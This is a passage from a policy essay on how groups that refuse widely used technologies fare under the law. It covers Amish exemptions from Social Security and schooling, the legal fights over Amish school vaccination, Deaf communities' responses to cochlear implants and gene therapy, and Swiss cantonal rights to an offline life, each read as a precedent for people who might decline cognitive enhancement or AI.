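The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic about people who own property. In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, he imagined an economy run by computer emulations of human brains, which work far faster than ordinary people. Ordinary people retire and live on their investments. Working people today could seize the savings of the retired but don't, and Hanson argued that the emulations would probably leave ordinary people's property alone too, because they would rely on the same laws to protect their own.

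This argument has some force, since investors would hesitate to put money into a country that had just confiscated pensions. But today's pensioners are also protected because they vote in large numbers, and because most workers have parents and expect to grow old. An enhanced person, or a company run by AI, would not expect to become unenhanced.

Governments can also confiscate one group's property and still protect everyone else's. In the 1970s, as Andersen and Ross describe, almost every oil exporter in the developing world seized the assets of foreign oil companies. These governments did not abolish private property, and they still needed foreign customers for their oil. They could seize these assets because the owners were easy to identify and had few local defenders.

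A retired person could become poor without anyone breaking the law. If data centres bid up the price of land and electricity, her savings would buy less, and a property tax based on the new land values could force her to sell her house. Kulveit and colleagues mention a related worry, raised by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, that people might become too weak to defend their property rights.

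Hanson's argument would work best if enhanced and unenhanced people owned the same assets through the same funds, and if no official register recorded who was enhanced. A government could then hardly take unenhanced people's savings without also taking its own supporters' savings.

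## How the Amish won exemptions from modern requirements

The Amish are a Christian group that began in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s and now lives almost entirely in North America. Officials can easily identify them by their plain clothes and horse-drawn buggies. Most of them don't vote and their faith forbids them to fight, so a government that forced modern life on them would face no armed resistance and lose few votes. Yet they have obtained exemptions from social security taxes and compulsory high school. They have also refused useful technologies for more than a century while their numbers grew.

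### How a congregation decides about a machine

An Amish congregation, called a church district, usually has 20 to 40 families. It follows a set of mostly unwritten rules, the Ordnung, about dress, conduct and technology. Baptised men and women review the rules twice a year, before communion, and their ministers look for near-unanimous agreement. Neighbouring districts often have different rules.

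When a new device appears, members ask what it would do to the community if everyone had one. Cars make it easy to live and work far from neighbours, so districts forbid members to own one but let them hire a driver. A telephone at home replaces visits, but people need one in an emergency, so many districts allow a shared telephone in a booth outside. Most refuse electricity from the public grid and run their tools on compressed air, batteries or solar panels. Ministers sometimes let a few members try a device for years before the district accepts or bans it.

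Refusing a technology is easier for people who do it together than for someone who does it alone. A teenager who is the only one in town without a phone gets left out when her friends arrange their evenings, but if nobody in her district has one, people still visit in person. Similarly, someone who declined an AI assistant on her own would have to keep up with colleagues who used one, while a community of decliners could set its own pace, at least for the work it did for itself.

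### Valentine Byler's horses

In 1955 Social Security, the US public pension system, began to cover self-employed farmers. The Amish pay income and property taxes, but they objected to the Social Security tax because they saw it as insurance. They believed that the church had to look after its own old people, and that members with government pensions would stop relying on one another. Some paid anyway. When others refused, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) took the money from their bank accounts.

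Valentine Byler, a farmer in western Pennsylvania, had no bank account from which the IRS could collect his unpaid Social Security tax. In April 1961 IRS agents walked into the field he was ploughing and took three of his horses. They sold the horses for $460, kept $308.96 for the tax and about $113 for expenses, and sent him the remaining $37.89.

Newspapers across the country condemned the seizure. That autumn the IRS stopped taking Amish property while a group of bishops asked Congress to change the law. Byler sued, then dropped the case because Amish teaching discourages lawsuits. Congress included an exemption in the Social Security amendments of 1965, the same law that created Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Under section 1402(g) of the tax code, a self-employed person can still apply for it on these conditions:

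- She belongs to a recognised religious sect and follows its established teachings, which oppose accepting public or private insurance for death, disability, old age or medical care.
- She waives all Social Security and Medicare benefits.
- The sect has provided for its dependent members for a substantial time, at a level that is reasonable given how its members live.
- The sect has existed continuously since 31 December 1950.

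The exemption from Social Security and Medicare taxes was easier to grant because the Amish who claimed it waived the benefits. At current rates, a self-employed Amish carpenter with $40,000 of profit avoids about $5,650 a year in these taxes, but she gives up her claim to a Social Security pension and Medicare hospital coverage.

Congress limited the exemption to sects that already existed by a set year, which stopped people from founding sects to avoid tax. The same rule would exclude any new community of people who decline cognitive enhancement. Because the cutoff is a fixed year rather than a minimum age, a community founded in 2027 could look after its members for two centuries and still not qualify. Its members could get the exemption only by joining a sect that met the cutoff.

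### Wisconsin v. Yoder

In 1968 officials in Green County, Wisconsin, prosecuted three fathers, two of them Old Order Amish and the third from a related Mennonite church. Their children, aged 14 and 15, had left school after the eighth grade, though state law required attendance until 16. A court fined each father $5. A Lutheran minister had recently set up a committee to defend the Amish, and its lawyer won the fathers' case in Wisconsin's supreme court. The state then appealed to the US Supreme Court.

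The fathers won again in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Chief Justice Warren Burger found that they had religious reasons for refusing to send their children to high school, because their faith and their way of life were inseparable. He also found that high school would seriously threaten both, because it taught competition and worldly success at the age when Amish children learn adult work and begin to think about baptism. Wisconsin therefore needed a strong enough reason to override their objection. The state argued that schooling prepares children to support themselves and take part in politics. Burger accepted those aims but thought one or two more years of school would do little for either. The Amish already trained their teenagers on farms and in workshops, and they worked hard, obeyed the law and took no welfare.

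Burger kept the ruling narrow. He doubted that many other groups could show as much. Henry David Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond, could not have done so, he said, because his choice was "philosophical and personal rather than religious".

Justice William Douglas dissented in part. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own religious beliefs kept her out of high school, and Douglas agreed with the ruling only as it applied to her father. He wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear from the other two. A child might wish to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer", he wrote, and a parent who ended her schooling at 14 could close off that life for good. The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, and that nobody claimed the children wanted to go. This was a fair answer in that case, but it left open what a court should do for a child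 who did want to go.

### Limits on religious exemptions

Edwin Lee, an Amish carpenter in Pennsylvania, employed other Amish men and paid no Social Security tax for them. The 1965 exemption did not help him because it covered only the self-employed. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court accepted that paying would violate his faith but ruled against him unanimously. It reasoned that the tax system could not work if denominations could withhold money from whatever they opposed, and that people who choose to go into business cannot impose their religious limits on laws that also bind others. In 1988 Congress granted most of what the Court had refused by extending the exemption to employees when both they and their employer belong to a qualifying sect.

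*Employment Division v. Smith* (1990) weakened religious claims much more. Two members of the Native American Church lost their jobs after taking peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, in a ceremony, and Oregon denied them unemployment benefits. The Supreme Court sided with Oregon, holding that religious objectors must obey a neutral law that applies to everyone, and that the state needs only a rational reason for such a law. The court warned that otherwise people could claim exemptions from almost every civic duty, including vaccination. The court did not overrule *Yoder*, which it treated as a case about parents' rights as well as religion.

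Congress restored a stricter test in 1993, but the Supreme Court ruled four years later that Congress could not impose it on the states. Many states have since passed similar laws, and some state courts interpret their constitutions' religious protections broadly, so an Amish family's protection depends partly on where it lives. Minnesota's supreme court, for example, let Amish drivers mark their buggies with reflective tape and a lantern instead of a bright orange triangle.

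### Vaccination in New York

New York began excusing children from school vaccination requirements on religious grounds in 1966. In 2018 and 2019 the state was the centre of the country's worst measles outbreak in over 25 years, and in June 2019 the legislature repealed the religious exemption but kept the medical one. An Amish father sued that September because his three children would have to leave their school, where all 24 pupils were Amish, according to Peaceful Societies (2019).

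The longest-running case concerns three small Amish schools. *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, sets out the facts. State health officials audited the schools in late 2021, found pupils without proof of vaccination, and fined the schools a total of $118,000. The law allows much larger fines, of up to $2,000 for each unvaccinated child for each day at school. The officials fined two of the schools as though every such child had attended for a single day. One of these, Dygert Road, owed $52,000, which implies 26 children. Fines for another hundred school days could have added $5.2 million.

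In May 2022, parents from the three schools gave the state a handwritten letter with 26 signatures, reproduced in Amish America's *Lawyers Say Amish Will Leave New York If They Lose* (2026). They apologised for causing trouble, thanked the state for its past protection, and said that relying on vaccines conflicted with trusting God. They also objected to vaccines developed using cells from aborted fetuses. One of their lawyers says the state could collect the fines only by taking the families' land.

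The schools lost in the district court in 2024 and on appeal in 2025. They then asked the Supreme Court to reconsider *Smith*, as SCOTUSblog's *Miller v. McDonald* records. In December 2025 the justices instead set aside the appeal ruling and told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, a decision from that summer letting parents withdraw young children from lessons with storybooks that conflicted with their religion. According to *Vaccines, Religious Liberty, and the GVR As Doctrinal Signal*, a 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review's online forum, the Supreme Court had never before set aside a ruling that upheld a vaccine mandate without religious exemptions.

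The appeals court reconsidered the case and reached the same result on 30 June 2026. Under *Mahmoud*, a state needs a very strong justification if its law burdens parents in the same way as the law in *Yoder*, by substantially interfering with a child's religious development. The judges held that the vaccination law does not do this because it does not affect what children learn or believe. The Amish had argued that an injection is a heavier burden than a lesson because parents can answer a lesson at home but cannot reverse an injection. The judges replied that a heavier burden may still be a different kind of burden, just as a large fine differs in kind from a short prison sentence.

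If a state required pupils to take a memory-enhancing drug, it could call the drug a condition of attendance, like a vaccine. Parents could answer that a drug that changes how a child thinks is much closer to the compulsory schooling in *Yoder*. They would also have a better public health argument than parents who refuse vaccines, because declining the drug would not expose other pupils to infection.

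The Amish also argued that a tiny, isolated population spreads less disease than all the medically exempt children in the state. The Second Circuit answered that nearly all the pupils in these schools are unvaccinated, and that the legislature had worried most about that kind of cluster. Persuasion may achieve some of the mandate's aims. Curtis (2026) writes in *New York Is Fining Amish Schools Over Vaccines* that when measles broke out among the Amish of Ohio in 2014, health officials worked with church members, many of whom accepted vaccines and stayed at home when infected. But most accepted the vaccine only after measles had arrived, and 383 people caught the disease.

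In autumn 2026 the schools asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again, and it had announced no decision by early December. On 3 December it refused a similar request, for an emergency exemption for the son of a Christian father in Maine, which repealed its own religious exemption in 2019. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) reports that two justices would have granted the exemption. The United States had lost its measles-elimination status in November. The refusal is a bad sign for the Amish, although it does not decide their case.

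Other recent disputes are about computers. In Mille Lacs County, Minnesota, officials replaced paper building permits with an online form during the Covid pandemic, according to a lawyer for two Amish congregations quoted by Hallowell (2026) in *First Liberty*. Some families then built without permits. The county later restored a paper form but charged $50 extra for it, and one man went to jail for building and living in his house. This account comes only from the Amish side. If it is accurate, the county made building a house an offence for people who refuse the internet, probably without intending to.

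### Why the Amish keep growing

The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimated the Amish population at about 410,000 in 2025, up from 178,000 in 2000. It grew by 3.4 per cent a year, enough to double every 21 years. Researchers usually estimate that at least 85 per cent of Amish children join the church as adults.

Large families matter as much as keeping young people in the community. If each couple has six children and 85 per cent stay, about five adults replace every two, and each generation is roughly two and a half times as large as the last. With two children per couple and the same share staying, each generation is 15 per cent smaller, and the community loses more than half its members in five generations. A community of people who decline enhancement and have families of ordinary size would therefore shrink unless it attracted converts, even if it kept its young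 people as well as the Amish do.

As their families grow, the Amish look for cheap land. New York has about 60 Amish settlements and 25,000 Amish people, and about three-quarters of those settlements date from after 2000, according to Amish America. Being able to move also gives the Amish a little bargaining power. The schools' lawyers say that families will leave New York if the schools lose. Their departure would hurt some rural towns but have little effect on the state as a whole, where about one resident in 800 is Amish.

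The Amish also depend on people who live differently from them. In many large settlements, most men no longer farm. They build furniture, sheds and houses, or work in factories, and sell much of what they make to people with cars and computers. Outbreaks are rarer because other people vaccinate their children. As pacifists, the Amish rely on outsiders to serve as soldiers and police. If AI made land expensive, or customers stopped paying extra for handmade goods, the Amish would find it harder to live apart, even if they kept every exemption.

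Public sympathy has helped the Amish throughout. The sight of tax agents taking a farmer's horses in spring did more for them than any lawsuit had. Twenty-two states supported the New York schools' first request to the Supreme Court, according to Amish America's *22 States Back The Amish In School Vaccine Fight*. Observer Today's *Clymer Amish return to Supreme Court* (2026), a local commentary, praises the plaintiffs' courage but takes no side on vaccines. People tend to see the Amish as harmless and old-fashioned. They might feel less warmly about a neighbour who refused an implant because she distrusted its maker, especially if they had accepted one themselves.

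### Children and the cost of leaving

High retention could mean that young people like Amish life, or that leaving is hard. Amish children grow up speaking a German dialect at home, finish school at about 14 and do not learn to drive. They choose whether to join the church as adults, usually between 18 and their early twenties, and those who leave before baptism can normally keep seeing family. Members who leave after baptism face shunning, and relatives may refuse to eat or do business with them. They have also earned no pension while exempt from Social Security. Qualifying for a retirement pension takes about ten years of contributions, so a self-employed woman who left at 60 would have to work until about 70 to get one of her own.

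The political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks a liberal state should guarantee little more than the right to leave one's community. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures society as a group of islands, each with its own way of life, and argues that the state should not make them liberal. He considers people free if they may leave, even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. He accepts that some communities will treat their members badly, but he fears that a state with the power to decide which upbringings are acceptable would use it against unpopular minorities first.

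Susan Okin, a feminist political theorist, replied in *"Mistresses of Their Own Destiny"* (2002) that the people with most reason to leave are often the least able to. She was writing about girls in patriarchal communities generally, who often get less education than boys and marry early, and who grow up believing that a good woman stays. A formal right to leave is of little use to a woman who has no qualifications, no money and several children, and who has never imagined living anywhere else.

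The formal right to leave a religious community may not include any share of its property. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), a colony of Hutterites, a group related to the Amish who own everything in common, had expelled several members for joining another church. The men asked for a share of the property they had worked for all their lives, and Canada's Supreme Court ruled that the colony owed them nothing.

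Evidence from the Amish supports Okin in part. The sociologist Thomas Meyers found that in a large Indiana settlement, people who had attended public schools were more likely to leave than those who had attended Amish schools. Parents who choose public schools may be less strict in other ways, so schooling may not be the whole cause. Still, the finding fits both Burger's claim that high school threatened the community and Douglas's claim that leaving school early closed off other ways of life. Both could be right, and a state could respect the exemption while making it easier to leave, for instance by offering free adult schooling and credit towards a pension.

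The value of a right to leave for the children of decliners would depend on the technology. Someone who grew up without an AI assistant could start using one in an afternoon, though learning to use it well might take longer. She could get an implant as an adult if she accepted the surgery. But if her parents had declined to select or edit embryos, she could not reverse that choice by leaving the community. Kukathas's argument is most convincing for technologies that people can adopt later.

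### What the Amish gave up

An exemption lets a group live by its own rules without changing anyone else's. Social Security still covers nearly all other workers, and Wisconsin still makes other teenagers go to school. Observer Today notes that the New York plaintiffs likewise want relief for themselves, not the end of the vaccination law. Legislators find such requests easy to grant because they lose little control by doing so.

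The Amish have little influence on the general rules. Most of their churches forbid members to hold public office, and few members vote. Even in 2004, when Republicans campaigned for Amish votes in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, only about 13 per cent of eligible Amish adults there voted. The Amish stayed out of politics for religious reasons long before 1965, so they did not exactly give up influence in exchange for exemptions. But staying out makes the exemptions less secure. The New York Senate repealed the religious exemption by 36 votes to 26, so five senators could have stopped it by changing sides. The state's Amish were probably too few to persuade five senators, and few of them voted.

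The Amish have more say within their own communities than most people do in theirs. An Amish woman helps decide whether her district will allow mobile phones, while hardly anyone else has ever voted on whether a technology should enter daily life. People who declined enhancement and made the same trade could keep AI out of their own schools and workshops, but they would have no more influence than before over their taxes, the hundred-clause loans banks offered them or the wars their country fought. That might suit people who wanted to live apart, but not a bookkeeper who wanted to understand her county's new property tax and argue about it.

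### Whether secular decliners could claim the same

Under *Yoder*, the US Constitution's protection of religious exercise does not extend to a personal philosophy like Thoreau's, so it would not cover someone who declined enhancement simply because they preferred an ordinary mind. Since *Smith*, even religious objectors often fail to win exemptions from neutral laws.

Secular decliners might do better with legislatures. During the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court read the draft law's exemption for religious objectors to cover men whose moral objections to war were as deeply held as religious convictions. The Court was interpreting an act of Congress, so other legislators could protect conscience as broadly. In Britain, employment tribunals already treat some serious philosophical beliefs, including ethical veganism, like religious ones under discrimination law. Someone who refused enhancement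 because she thought it wrong to redesign people might qualify there, but probably not someone who refused because she disliked surgery, though she could rely on the ordinary right to refuse medical treatment.

Decliners scattered among the general population would struggle to meet conditions like those in the 1965 law. An Amish widow can give up her pension because her church will feed and house her. A decliner who knew no others could sign the same waiver, but nobody would be obliged to look after her in old age, and the state would probably end up supporting her. Decliners who wanted such an exemption would first have to build something like a mutual aid society, with members who stayed for decades and paid one another's hospital bills.

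People who decline enhancement might also be too numerous to exempt so easily. The Amish are about 0.12 per cent of the US population, so the government can excuse them from a tax without noticeably raising anyone else's. If a fifth of the population declined enhancement and asked for exemptions that shifted costs onto everyone else, the reasoning in *Lee* would apply to them with much more force. But a group that large would also have enough votes to help write the general rules, and the Amish never had that many.

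## Deaf communities and the cochlear implant

Unlike the Amish, Deaf communities mostly cannot raise their own next generation. About 95 per cent of deaf and hard-of-hearing children have hearing parents, according to *Language and Cognitive Development in Bimodal Bilingual Deaf Children in Hearing Families*. In 1990, US regulators approved the cochlear implant for children, which allowed those parents to choose a device that gives a deaf child some hearing. Many deaf adults did not want the implant for themselves and objected to hearing parents choosing it for infants. Their dispute is probably the closest precedent for people who decline cognitive enhancement, because they rejected a device that most other people thought was an obvious improvement.

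### What the implant does

A cochlear implant has a processor, worn behind the ear, that picks up sound and sends a coded signal through the skin to a receiver under the scalp. Electrodes in the cochlea, the spiral part of the inner ear, stimulate the auditory nerve directly. The first model approved for children had 22 channels, while a healthy cochlea has about 3,500 cells that pass sound to the nerve. An implant therefore gives a much coarser signal than normal hearing.

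Age matters because children learn a first language most easily in their early years. *Cochlear Implantation in Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder* gives 12 to 18 months as the best age for surgery. The first children to get implants were usually over five. The researcher Karen Kirk recalled in the CDC's *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention* (2001) that they could pick out rhythm and vowels but understood little by listening alone. Results improved as the devices got better and surgeons operated earlier. Many children now follow speech well in a quiet room, though results vary widely and background noise is still difficult. People born deaf who get their first implant as adults rarely do as well.

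### Deafness as membership of a language community

Writers often use a capital D for people who identify with Deaf culture. In *Defending Deaf Culture*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2005) argues that Deaf people are more like an ethnic group than a set of patients. They have their own languages, schools, clubs and sporting competitions. Much of their disadvantage comes from how hearing people have arranged society, and most of the difficulty of talking to neighbours would disappear if everyone learned to sign. Some disadvantage would remain, since a deaf cyclist cannot hear a lorry behind her. Sparrow replies that deaf people may notice gesture and movement better, and that deafness is an advantage in very noisy places. Deaf people can be a linguistic minority even if deafness is a disability, and the law often treats them as both disabled and a minority.

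Deaf communities also had historical reasons to distrust hearing experts. Gallaudet University's *Human Diversity & Our Shared Future* recounts that an international congress of educators voted in 1880 to remove sign languages from deaf schools, and the effects lasted nearly a century. Nazi Germany later sterilised thousands of deaf people. In both cases, officials said they were acting for deaf people's benefit.

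In *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991), the US National Association of the Deaf (NAD) "deplores" the 1990 approval, which relied on the manufacturer's data from 200 children. The NAD complains that the regulator formally consulted surgeons, manufacturers and parents but no deaf organisations, and that nobody had shown a benefit for children deaf from an early age. It asks hospitals to refuse to implant these children. Its main ethical argument would apply even to a perfect device. It suggests that most Americans would not want science to turn a minority child into a member of the majority, even to spare the child hardship.

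In 2000 the National Association of the Deaf (NAD) replaced its earlier position on implants with a statement that respects parents' right to choose one. The statement describes the implant as a tool and not a cure, notes that many people with implants sign and take part in Deaf life, and urges parents to keep signing after surgery. The evidence had changed, and so had the membership the NAD hoped to attract. Its earlier appeal to hospitals had also failed. Thousands of parents had by then chosen implants for their deaf children, and condemning implants would have meant condemning those parents and eventually the children.

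### How other people's choices shrink the group

Suppose 1,000 deaf children are born in a country, 50 of them to Deaf parents, who all bring up their children to sign. If half of the hearing parents do the same, the next generation has 525 signers. If only a tenth do, it has 145, which is 72 per cent fewer, even though the Deaf parents' choices are the same in both cases.

De Raeve and Wouters (2013) report in *Accessibility to cochlear implants in Belgium* that 93 per cent of severely or profoundly deaf preschool children in Flanders, in northern Belgium, had implants by 2010. Sorkin (2013), in *Access to cochlear implantation*, puts the rate above 90 per cent in the United Kingdom, counting children implanted up to their mid-teens. She puts it at about 50 per cent in the United States and lower still in Japan. The US rate has hardly changed since then. Park, Culbertson and colleagues (2026),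 in *Determinants of Cochlear Implant Evaluation Completion and Uptake in Children*, still put it at about half of the children who meet the traditional criteria.

Many American children go without cochlear implants because they lack access, not because their parents declined. Sorkin's *Cochlear implantation in the world's largest medical device market* lists Deaf community politics as only one probable cause of the low US rate, alongside poor funding for low-income families, weak referral systems and doctors who know little about implants. In Britain, by contrast, the National Health Service pays for every child who qualifies.

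Signing schools have lost pupils too, but implants are not the only reason. A 1975 federal law moved many disabled American children into ordinary schools, 15 years before regulators approved implants for children. Nebraska closed its state school for the deaf in 1998. In Flanders, De Raeve and Wouters found that a growing number of deaf pupils attended regular schools and that they used fewer interpreters. When a signing school closes, deaf children with hearing parents lose the place where they usually learn Deaf culture from other deaf people.

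The number of signers is harder to track. In 2004 the linguist Trevor Johnston estimated that Australia had about 6,500 deaf signers, far fewer than earlier estimates, and warned that the number would fall. Yet the census counted about 16,000 people using Australian sign language at home in 2021, up from 10,000 in 2016. That figure includes hearing people. American Sign Language has also become a popular foreign language at US colleges, so a sign language can gain users even while fewer deaf children grow up depending on it.

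### Signing with an implant

If implanted children also learned to sign, the technology would threaten Deaf culture much less. Many clinicians have advised against signing, fearing that a child who can sign has less reason to practise listening. In a 2017 study of 97 American children with implants, Ann Geers and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of those whose parents never signed reached age-appropriate spoken language, compared with 39 per cent of those whose parents signed for three years or more.

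Critics replied that parents may have kept signing because their children were struggling with speech, and that most of these parents were beginners at signing. Other studies suggest the opposite. *Impact of ASL Exposure on Spoken Phonemic Discrimination in Adult CI Users* describes one in which 66 children taught with both signs and speech understood more spoken words than 81 taught with speech alone, though only if they had received their implants before age five. In another, children taught only speech spoke more clearly, but bilingual children were more verbally fluent. A small study of five implanted children with Deaf parents, who had signed fluently from birth, found that they spoke English about as well as hearing children from signing families. This suggests that good early signing does not prevent good speech, but it does not show that hearing parents who are still learning to sign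 would get the same result.

Not teaching a child with an implant to sign is also riskier than teaching them. If the implant works badly, a child who never learned to sign may have no full language at all, while a child who learns to sign and turns out not to need it has spent some time on a second language. The Deaf philosopher Teresa Blankmeyer Burke told Pacific Standard, in *When Deafness Is Medicalized*, that even partial access to language is harmful. This is a good reason to teach both signed and spoken language until doctors can predict which children will do well with an implant.

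### Sparrow's argument and the child's interests

Sparrow asks what would follow if engineers built a "bionic ear" that gave perfect hearing. His answer depends on why culture matters. On a liberal view, culture matters because it gives people self-respect and a range of choices. Hearing culture is much larger and offers more choices, so every deaf child should get the device, and parents who refuse it may be wronging their child. On a communitarian view, people judge which opportunities are worth having by the standards of their own culture. Deaf parents can then reasonably prefer a Deaf life for their child, and hearing parents can reasonably prefer a hearing one.

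Sparrow thinks each family should decide whether a deaf child gets an implant. But nearly all deaf children have hearing parents, so leaving the choice to families would eventually destroy Deaf culture. He therefore objects to government funding for research into implants for children born deaf, because it helps to end one of the citizens' cultures, while stopping the research would not endanger hearing culture. He argues that parents have a strong claim against a state that bans an existing device, but a weaker claim to have the state invent one.

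Critics answer that the culture's survival is not the child's responsibility. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future", meaning that parents should not close off major choices before a child can make them. The bioethicist Dena Davis applied this to deafness and concluded that deliberately having a deaf child violates the right. An implanted child can still learn to sign at twenty, but a deaf adult who never had an implant will probably never learn to follow speech by ear. Sparrow can answer that someone who learns at twenty will sign as a non-native and remain partly an outsider, so either choice closes off some options. That is true, but many more jobs and friendships depend on speech than on signing.

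Sparrow also tends to understate a problem with the objection about research funding. Withholding an implant from a hearing couple's baby so that strangers have more people to sign with treats the baby as a means of keeping a community going. His argument is stronger as a claim about who gets consulted, since the NAD had no formal role in a decision that would cut its future membership by at least half.

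### The first gene therapies

In April 2026 the FDA approved Otarmeni, the first gene therapy for deafness. It treats children and adults with two faulty copies of the OTOF gene, whose inner ears detect sound but cannot pass the signal to the nerve. A surgeon infuses a working copy of the gene into the cochlea. Hearing improved in 16 of the 20 children whose results the agency could assess. The University of Washington's *FDA Approves First and Only Gene Therapy for Genetic Hearing Loss* reports that with longer follow-up 42 per cent of participants could hear normally, including whispers. The manufacturer, Regeneron, supplies it free in the United States. WVBO's *Children's Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy* (2026) reported that one hospital had treated two children by late August.

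Only about 50 American newborns a year have this form of deafness. But in the same month, doctors treated the first child in a trial of a therapy for deafness linked to the GJB2 gene, the most common genetic cause of deafness in North America and Europe. Otarmeni is not for use in an ear that already has an implant. If later therapies have the same limit, some parents will have to choose between getting an implant now and waiting for a possible cure while their child's best years for learning speech pass.

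In *Standing Our Ground* (2026), the National Association of the Deaf "firmly opposes" using gene therapy to alter hearing status, a harder line than it takes on implants. One likely reason is that a child with an implant is still deaf when she takes the processor off, so she might still join the Deaf community, while a child with normal hearing has much less reason to. Gallaudet University, which teaches mainly deaf students, takes a softer position. It reports that deaf people disagree about the therapies, and respects families' choices but wants Deaf people to lead decisions about the technology. In *Implants and ethnocide*, Sparrow warned that genetic tests for deafness were also a serious threat, because prospective parents can use them to avoid having a deaf child.

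### What Deaf people won by organising

In March 1988 Gallaudet's trustees chose a hearing president over two deaf finalists. The university had never had a deaf president in its 124 years. Students blocked the gates, boycotted classes and marched to the Capitol. They demanded a deaf president, the resignation of the board's chair, a deaf majority on the board and no punishment for protesters. They won all four demands within a week. They succeeded partly because they had bargaining power. The university could not run without them, and Congress, which paid most of its budget, was watching on television.

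Two years later the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) required hospitals, courts and many businesses to provide interpreters or other aids where deaf people need them to communicate effectively, unless this would impose an undue burden. Canada's Supreme Court reached a similar result for hospitals in *Eldridge v. British Columbia* (1997). New Zealand made its sign language official in 2006, Britain recognised British Sign Language in 2022, and South Africa made its sign language the country's twelfth official language in 2023. The British law requires the government to report on how it promotes the language but gives nobody a new right to an interpreter.

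None of this slowed the spread of cochlear implants. The Flemish parliament recognised Flemish Sign Language in 2006, and by 2010 nearly all of the region's young deaf children had implants. Deaf people were gaining political standing just as the number of children who would grow up signing was falling. Legislators could grant both language recognition and funding for implants, since recognition cost little and the funding pleased hearing parents.

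### Whether refusing the device forfeits accommodation

The lawyer Bonnie Poitras Tucker, who is deaf, argued in 1998 that deafness becomes an "elective disability" once an implant can relieve it, and that society then owes less to those who refuse one. Cost gives the argument some force. Suppose an implant and its therapy cost $100,000, and a pupil without one needs an interpreter for 1,000 hours a year at $60 an hour. The interpreter would cost more than the implant and therapy within two years, and taxpayers could fairly ask why they should pay for the parents' preference.

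But the pupil did not choose her deafness, and by the time she is old enough to decide about surgery, it will probably help her much less than it would have at age one. Even with implants, many people still rely on captions or interpreters in lectures and meetings. And even an adult who became deaf late in life, and who could benefit greatly, would have to accept an operation on her head to be treated equally.

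American law has largely rejected Tucker's conclusion. In 2000 a federal court in Maryland ruled that a hospital worker with asthma was not disabled under the ADA, partly because she had refused medication that would have controlled it. Congress changed the test in 2008, and courts must now ignore the benefits of hearing aids and cochlear implants when they decide whether someone is disabled. Under federal guidance, nobody has to use such a device to be covered. An employer may still turn down a person who cannot do the job even with reasonable accommodation.

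Benefit systems are stricter. US Social Security can refuse disability payments to someone who rejects prescribed treatment that would let her work, unless she has a good reason, such as a serious surgical risk. Under German law, claimants are also expected to accept treatment, but they can refuse anything that involves considerable pain or a substantial intrusion on the body. Health insurers have influenced the choice mostly through what they cover. Medicare covers cochlear implants but not ordinary hearing aids, and in 2000 the NAD asked private insurers to cover both.

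Courts have also had to decide whether parents may refuse an implant for their child. In Germany, two deaf parents refused one for their toddler because they thought the risks were too great. According to fluter, the hospital's lawyer contacted the youth welfare office, which referred the case to the family court in Goslar. The Deutscher Gehörlosen-Bund's *Die Dokumentation zur Fachtagung „Cochlea Implantat“* (2020) reports that the court ruled in January 2019 that the boy's welfare was not in danger and that a "compulsion to hear" would conflict with the UN disability convention. Even the German implant users' society DCIG (2025) agrees that surgeons should never implant a child against the parents' will. In 2002, a Michigan judge also left the decision to a deaf mother, while saying that implants would probably help her two sons.

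These parents could give their children a full language at home. Hearing parents who refused an implant and never learned to sign would be in a much weaker position. The *Implantable hearing devices position statement* (2016) from Britain's National Deaf Children's Society supports parents who decline an implant, but only if they do not neglect the child's need for language.

### How far the comparison reaches

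People who decline enhancement would have a demographic advantage over Deaf people, because most of their children would be born into families that had also declined, while most deaf children are born to hearing parents. Like the Amish, they could lose members only if children left or families stayed small. But they would have less to hold them together. A Deaf person who moves to a new city can look for others who share her language, whereas decliners would speak the same language as everyone else and might not know one another.

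Disability law might not cover people with ordinary minds, but decliners could still borrow the principle that nobody must accept surgery in exchange for equal treatment. That would be a strong argument against an employer or a court that wanted a decliner to have a brain implant. It would hardly help someone who refused an AI assistant and asked her county to keep a human clerk, because the county could reply that the assistant requires no surgery and that she could stop using it at any time.

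## Swiss votes on a right to live offline

Two Swiss cantons give residents grounds to demand a human clerk. Geneva's voters added a "right to an offline life" to the canton's constitution in June 2023, with about 94 per cent in favour, and Neuchâtel followed in November 2024. A year later, Zurich's voters rejected a stronger version. All three votes concerned websites and apps, which do not alter the mind or body, but they are the most direct recent attempts to protect people who refuse a technology nearly everyone else uses.

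The right to live offline is one part of "digital integrity", an idea that Alexis Roussel, a former president of the Swiss Pirate Party, proposed more than a decade ago. The Swiss constitution protects people's physical and mental integrity. Roussel wants the law to treat misuse of someone's data in the same way, as harm to them as a person rather than as the owner of the data, according to Swissinfo's *How Swiss federalism is helping the rise of a new digital right*.

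### What Geneva and Neuchâtel adopted

Under Article 21A of Geneva's constitution, digital integrity includes protection against the misuse of data, security online, an offline life and a right to be forgotten. The article does not define an offline life. In the committee debate recorded in *Rapport de la commission des Droits de l'Homme* (Zuber-Roy and Vanek, 2022), an official explained that the drafters had wanted to clarify the new right but leave room for interpretation, and one member expected the courts to develop it. Because data protection between private parties is a federal matter, the article binds the canton but not private companies, and a bank in Geneva can still insist that its customers use an app.

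Neuchâtel copied most of Geneva's article. The committee that prepared Neuchâtel's version explained more clearly what living offline means in the Grand Conseil de Neuchâtel's *Rapport de la commission législative au Grand Conseil* (2024). Residents can deal with the administration without going online and reach a human being there, and public employees can ignore unreasonable demands outside working hours. The committee expected no new spending.

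The canton's government replied that the article was symbolic and added no new right (Conseil d'État de Neuchâtel's *Avis du Conseil d'État au Grand Conseil* (2024)). It could point to detailed existing rules on data protection, but the only rule it cited on offline life was about when public employees have to work, which doesn't help residents who need in-person service. The offline right may therefore have added more than the rest of the article.

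### What the right has changed so far

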